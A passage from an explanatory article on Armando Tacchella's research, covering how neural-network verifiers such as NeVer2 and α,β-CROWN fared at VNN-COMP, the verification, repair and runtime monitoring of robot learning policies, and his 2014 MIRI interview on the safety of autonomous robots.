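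If the resulting counterexample is spurious, NeVer2 splits the problem into two cases at an unstable neuron. In one case the total is negative and the output is 0, and in the other the output equals the total. Both cases describe that neuron exactly. The search then resembles a backtracking SAT solver's and has the same weakness, since *n* unstable neurons can produce up to 2^*n* cases.

### NeVer2 against the leading verifiers

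Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers at VNN-COMP, an annual competition. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. NeVer2 competed in 2024, on four of the twelve main benchmarks. The winner was α,β-CROWN, by a team led from the University of Illinois. Like NeVer2, it calculates bounds and splits cases, but it runs much of the computation on graphics processors.

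| 2024 benchmark | Adjustable numbers (parameters) per network | Solved by NeVer2 | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 161 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 627 of 1,080 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classification | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 28 of 180 | 158 of 180 |
| Synthetic two-input networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |

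The last row is doubtful. Brix and colleagues credit NeVer2 with 23 proofs and 9 counterexamples, but the three other tools that solved all 32 problems each have 15 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The two counts cannot both be right, and the organisers do not explain the difference.

NeVer2 officially came sixth of eight. The two tools below it had lost points for writing correct answers in the wrong format, and once the organisers corrected for this, NeVer2 was last. Skipping eight benchmarks lowered its total, but it was also well behind α,β-CROWN on three of the four it entered.

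NeVer2 was not among the seven tools ranked in 2025. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, again ranked α,β-CROWN first, with 1,567 points out of 1,600. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, came second with 1,430. It learns from conflicts as modern SAT solvers do, so this technique from Tacchella's early field is now competitive in verifying neural networks. The next competition was scheduled for July 2026 in Lisbon, according to Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*.

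The 2025 competition also had a new benchmark for catching faulty verifiers. Its designer generated 100 SAT formulas with known answers and translated each into a ReLU network, so that any wrong verdict would show. QBFEVAL's organisers had difficulty checking results in 2010 because some formulas had no known answer.

### What can be verified in 2026

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters and classifies photographs. In 2024 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 requirements set for this network. They ranged from allowing changes to a single pixel to allowing small changes to all 150,528 input values, and each covered only altered versions of one photograph.

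Size is only a rough guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN settled 84 of 200 questions about a vision transformer, a type of image network, with about 70,000 parameters. This score is not directly comparable because the designers had removed the questions that a simple method could answer. But a transformer's more complicated calculations also make it harder to bound. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025), the best tools can check robustness for some networks with over a million neurons, but networks with more than a few million remain difficult.

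Large language models are well beyond what these verifiers can handle. The sentence-classification benchmark comes closest. One of its tasks is to detect whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input, not the language model itself.

Most verifiers also assume exact real numbers, but computers round after each operation, so the program that runs can behave differently from the network in the proof. Manino and colleagues give the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of the logistic curve. Its output never decreases as the input rises in exact arithmetic, but in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, raising the input from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. Such errors can add up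 across a network and invalidate a safety proof.

One remedy is to verify the program code itself. Manino and colleagues tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code, the largest with about 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases and a wrong one in 3%.

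## Safe learning robots and Tacchella's views on AI safety

The network in the robot-arm experiment only predicted where the arm would be. A robot that learns how to act is harder to verify, because each movement changes the situation for the next one and the same action can have different results. To keep such robots safe, Tacchella and his colleagues tried verifying the learned behaviour before use, repairing it if it failed, and monitoring the robot while it ran.

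### Verifying learned behaviour

*Safe Learning with Real-Time Constraints* (Metta, Natale and colleagues, 2010) describes the first test, in which a robot played air hockey against a human and learned to concede fewer goals. The robot had to react in real time, and its control system had to stay safe while it learned. According to Tacchella's CV, the team modelled the system as a hybrid automaton, which combines separate modes (such as "waiting" and "striking") with quantities that change continuously, such as the arm's position. They then checked this model against the requirements. In their experiments, the approach could keep the robot safe without making it much worse at the game.

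Later studies used reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries out actions and learns to prefer those that earn a higher reward. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state. Because the policies in these studies were partly random, the team now defined "safe" as having a computed probability of harm below a chosen limit, and did not try to prove that harm was impossible.

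In *Ensuring safety of policies learned by reinforcement*, Pathak, Pulina and colleagues (2013) applied this to the iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. It had to reach for objects without hitting nearby obstacles. The learning took place in a simulator so that early mistakes would not damage the robot.

To make the policy checkable, the team designed the low-level arm movements by hand, imitating human ones, as Pathak, Pulina and colleagues explain in *Hierarchical Abstraction for Verifiable Learning*. Learning then only had to choose among a limited set of actions in a limited set of states. Together with the policy, these form a discrete-time Markov chain, a model that gives the probability of going from each state to each other state in one step. If *P*(*s*, *s*′) is that probability, the risk *p* of ever colliding from state *s* is

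*p*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *s*′) · *p*(*s*′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states *s*′. The risk is 1 in a collision state and 0 in any state from which the robot can no longer collide. A program called a probabilistic model checker solves these equations for all states together.

Suppose that each attempt to reach an object succeeds with probability 0.90, ends in a collision with probability 0.02, and otherwise puts the robot back where it started. The probability *p* of ever colliding then satisfies *p* = 0.02 + 0.08*p*, so *p* is about 2.2%. The team wrote its requirements in probabilistic computation tree logic, which can express a condition such as "the probability of ever colliding is at most 1%", and this robot would fail to meet that condition.

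Pathak and colleagues found that adjusting the rewards during training, for example by punishing collisions more heavily, could reduce the risk only up to a point. In *Is verification a requisite for safe adaptive robots?*, Pathak, Metta and Tacchella (2014) add that learning to balance several goals, such as speed and safety, is not enough to make a robot's behaviour safe overall. The three researchers also note that other safe-learning methods produced policies that always choose the same action in a given state, which they considered less flexible or effective in practice.

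The method's main weakness is that it needs a limited number of separate states, whereas joint angles vary continuously. Dividing each of six joint angles into 100 steps would give a trillion combinations. One possible compromise was a learning method based on "U-trees", which divides the states according to the robot's experience instead of using a fine grid everywhere. The computed risk could also be wrong if the real arm moves differently from the simulated one.

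### Repairing a policy that fails

When a policy is too risky, the model checker can produce a counterexample, in this case a set of paths that lead to harm. In 2015 Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues published a repair method in *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models* and illustrated it with a small example.

A ball and a robot each move between two places. At every step, each of them stays or moves with equal probability. The robot catches the ball when they are in the same place, but a catch at place 2 is dangerous. If they start in different places, the risk of a dangerous catch is 1/2.

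Suppose the robot is at place 1 and the ball is at place 2. The repair raises the probability that the robot stays at place 1 from 0.5 to 0.7:

| What happens next | Risk from there | Probability before repair | Probability after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch at place 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Both stay where they are | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| They swap places | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Catch at place 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

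Weighting each risk by its probability gives 0.5 before the repair and 0.4 after it. The real improvement is larger because the robot may return to this situation and benefit each time. Solving the equations again gives a risk of 1/3. If the robot starts at place 2 and the ball at place 1, the risk falls to 4/9. The example lets the robot's probability of staying vary between 0.1 and 0.9 at each place, and the best settings within those limits would reduce the risk to 1/10 from either start.

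On a larger model, the program repeats four steps:

1. Calculate the risk from every state, and stop if the risk from the start is within the limit.
2. Find the most probable path from the start to the dangerous state.
3. Choose a state on that path and make its less dangerous next states more likely. If no state on the path allows this, try the next most probable path.
4. Go back to step 1, or give up if no path offers a repair.

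The program gives priority to states near the end of the path, because changing them later could undo an earlier repair. Pathak and colleagues proved that each repair lowers the risk from at least one state without raising it from any other. Ezio Bartocci and colleagues had proposed in 2011 to treat the whole repair as a single optimisation problem, but that approach failed even on very small systems in the new paper's experiments.

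The faster method does not guarantee the smallest possible change to the policy. It also takes little account of how well the robot still does its job.

Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella (2018) combined verification and repair in *Verification and repair of control policies for safe reinforcement learning*. They compared several kinds of repair and found their own more effective than comparable methods. The comparison used artificially generated problems, so it is weak evidence of how the methods would rank on real robots.

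A robot may also change after it leaves the factory. In *A Case for Robust AI in Robotics* (2015), Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella proposed two rounds of checks for a robot that works beside a person. In the factory, experts train the robot in simulation and ship it only if its policy passes. At home, the owner can adapt the robot to the house or to personal preferences. Either change could make it unsafe, so the robot learns in simulation again and repeats the check. If the new policy fails, the program repairs it and rechecks it before the robot uses it.

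The same three researchers tested the approach in a factory-to-home scenario in *Testing a learn-verify-repair approach for safe human-robot interaction* (2015). They wanted to know whether the risk of hitting a person would be negligible and whether repair could correct unsafe changes the user made. However, they wrote in the first of these papers that the state of the art was not yet entirely satisfactory for such cases.

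### Monitoring a robot while it runs

Monitoring was next on the research agenda, according to the slides for a conference talk in September 2015, *Verification-Enhanced Learning for Safe Human-Robot Interaction*. In them, Pathak, Pulina and Tacchella (2015) distinguish four kinds of safety:

- Intrinsic safety would make it impossible even to model an unsafe robot, which they thought unlikely.
- Safety by construction comes from following strict design rules, as engineers usually do.
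- Demonstrable safety means proving that a design reduces unwanted events to an acceptable level. They described this as their own contribution.
- Monitorable safety means ensuring that the robot recognises actions that lead to unwanted events.

A runtime monitor is a small program that checks a safety condition while the robot is running. It only has to follow what happens, so it avoids the huge number of possible states that makes verification in advance difficult. Leofante, Vuotto and colleagues (2016) combined runtime monitoring with verification in advance in *Combining static and runtime methods to achieve safe standing-up for humanoid robots*. Programmers often script the standing-up movements by hand. The team aimed to make such a script more stable and safer by using these two methods together with reinforcement learning.

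Most of the later work on monitoring concerns behaviour trees, which organise a robot's decisions. In one branch of a tree for fetching a bottle, the robot might go to the kitchen, find the bottle and pick it up, moving on only when each step succeeds. In another branch, it might ask a person for help if the first branch fails. Engineers can change or reuse one branch without rewriting the rest.

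In *A Toolchain to Design, Execute, and Monitor Robots Behaviors* (2021), Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues describe software they built for designing, running and monitoring such robots. Skills, such as grasping, are at the ends of the branches. Each skill is a chart of states, and each state sends the robot a command to move or to sense something. The skills run at the same time, so a fault may appear only when messages between components arrive in a particular order.

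In a companion paper, *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification*, Colledanchise, Cicala and colleagues (2021) therefore precisely modeled how the tree and the other components exchange messages. They also defined a language for writing requirements, from which engineers can build monitors. One requirement might be that the robot never drives off while its arm is stretched out. They tried the method in simulation and on a real robot, and concluded that it was feasible in a realistic application.

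The monitors in the toolchain warn the user when the robot violates a requirement, which would be too late to prevent a collision, for example. An engineer would need to set an earlier warning, such as when a person comes within half a metre. Engineers design these trees and skills themselves, so this research is less directly about learning than the iCub studies.

Tacchella's CV lists three European projects in this area, each with Tacchella as scientific lead: CARVE (2017–2018), on robot behaviours that engineers can combine and verify; SCOPE (2019–2020), on combining skills with verified properties; and CONVINCE (from 2022), on robots that adapt their decisions to the situation. dblp lists two related 2025 conference papers with Stefano Bernagozzi as first author. One is about generating and monitoring the code that makes a robot's decisions, and the other about using models to verify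 and monitor robots that must be both safe and responsive.

### The 2014 interview

Tacchella set out his views on the safety of autonomous machines in an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, published on 2 March 2014. At the time, Muehlhauser headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit concerned with the long-term risks of AI.

Before the interview, Tacchella told Muehlhauser that he doubted strongly autonomous robots would appear until someone could show convincingly that they were harmless to their surroundings. Aircraft makers rely on careful design ("correct by construction") and a record of safe operation ("proven in use"). Tacchella did not expect these to be enough for such robots, and concluded that formal analysis would matter even more for robots than for other machines.

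Muehlhauser asked whether companies and governments would wait, given the money and military advantage at stake. Tacchella accepted that engineers face such pressure and that accidents could happen. For robots with little autonomy or little chance of causing serious harm, he expected makers to tolerate some incidents and continue with ordinary risk analysis. But if a robot was both highly autonomous and dangerous, he thought makers would be strongly deterred from using traditional methods beyond their limits.

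His example was a shipping company that buys a fleet of Google's self-driving cars to deliver parcels with nobody inside. In 2014 he considered this technically feasible but did not expect it "any time soon", for four reasons. The first was the ethical question of whether people want a machine that can decide, for instance, to run down a pedestrian. He said an autopilot can also kill people by failing, but not by its own "will". The second was the technical problem that a driverless car has nobody ready to press an emergency stop, whereas an aircraft has trained pilots who can take over from the autopilot. The third was cost, which might be too high even if the technology could ensure safety. The fourth was legal, since an accident could involve the car maker, the AI supplier, the company that put the system together and the operator, and it was unclear which would be liable.

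### The forecast and driverless taxis

Tacchella was right that driverless cars would take time. Google's project became Waymo, which opened fully driverless taxi rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, more than six years after the interview. It later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities.

The deterrent he described was also real. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a rival company, hit and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi service the following year.

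His argument that such vehicles would need formal analysis has held up less well. Waymo has based its case for safety largely on road tests, simulation and comparisons of its crash rate with that of human drivers. This is much closer to "proven in use" than to a mathematical proof, and it was enough for the taxis to enter service. Crash statistics can show that accidents are rare on the roads where the cars already drive, but they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar conditions or new software, where formal analysis could still help.

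### A safer mind and a safer body

Muehlhauser also asked about a 1999 argument by a researcher named Levitt. Most commercial robots followed control theory, in which engineers model possible events in advance and program a response to each. Levitt argued that robots in homes and on roads would meet too many unexpected events for this to work, and would have to weigh decisions themselves.

Tacchella agreed that control theory alone was not enough, but saw a difficulty with Levitt's solution. Even plain true/false reasoning can take exponential time, and a moving robot cannot wait indefinitely for answers and often needs them at predictable intervals. Verifying the robot before use would not be enough either, because there are too many possible states and most of the situations it will meet are hard to describe beforehand.

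He therefore expected engineers to combine several methods. They would design the robot according to strict rules, then verify and test the design. While the robot ran, lightweight monitors would check, without deep reasoning, that certain safety conditions always held. He suggested that programs could generate these monitors during design, and much of his later research on behaviour trees follows this plan.

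Tacchella added that a safer "mind" requires a safer "body". He pointed to soft robotics, which uses flexible materials. A robot that gives way when it touches someone is less likely to hurt them, and its safety may be easier to reason about because fewer of its mistakes are dangerous.

He also acknowledged that proving that a network such as the one checked by NeVer stays within its limits does not reveal which neurons carry out which rule. But a counterexample shows where the network fails, so the user can collect more training data around that point.

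### "Bottom-up" and "top-down" safety research

Muehlhauser called Tacchella's approach "bottom-up", because it extends methods that already work on today's limited systems. "Top-down" research starts by imagining the AI of several decades from now. Muehlhauser's examples of top-down research included work on how an AI that can rewrite its own decision-making code could reason consistently about the changes.

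Tacchella did not know the examples and found them much more "visionary" than his own suggestions. He acknowledged an engineer's bias towards bottom-up work, which he preferred to call "reductionist" and "pragmatic". He favoured this approach largely because of timing, since existing technology already allowed autonomous cars to drive around. If such robots were to become products within a few years, he thought researchers should use existing science to make them trustworthy.

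He nevertheless valued some speculative work, especially a 1994 paper by Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, *The First Law of Robotics*. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, allow one to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni argued that researchers needed a credible and practical way to make autonomous agents obey this rule before releasing them into the real world. Tacchella said he would not have written such a paper himself, but that it had made AI researchers more concerned about the problem and given him useful guidelines and vocabulary. He was still using it in 2015, when the slides on human-robot interaction quoted its warning that the second half of Asimov's rule is very hard to formalise.

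Five months after the interview, MIRI (2014) argued for looking further ahead. It said that a general AI, able to act on its own in any field, would be especially hard to verify, and that its safety problems might not simply be larger versions of those in specialised systems. If so, methods developed for today's robots might not work for general AI. Tacchella's argument does not settle this question, since it concerns robots expected to reach the market within a few years. The interview does not discuss language models or human extinction.
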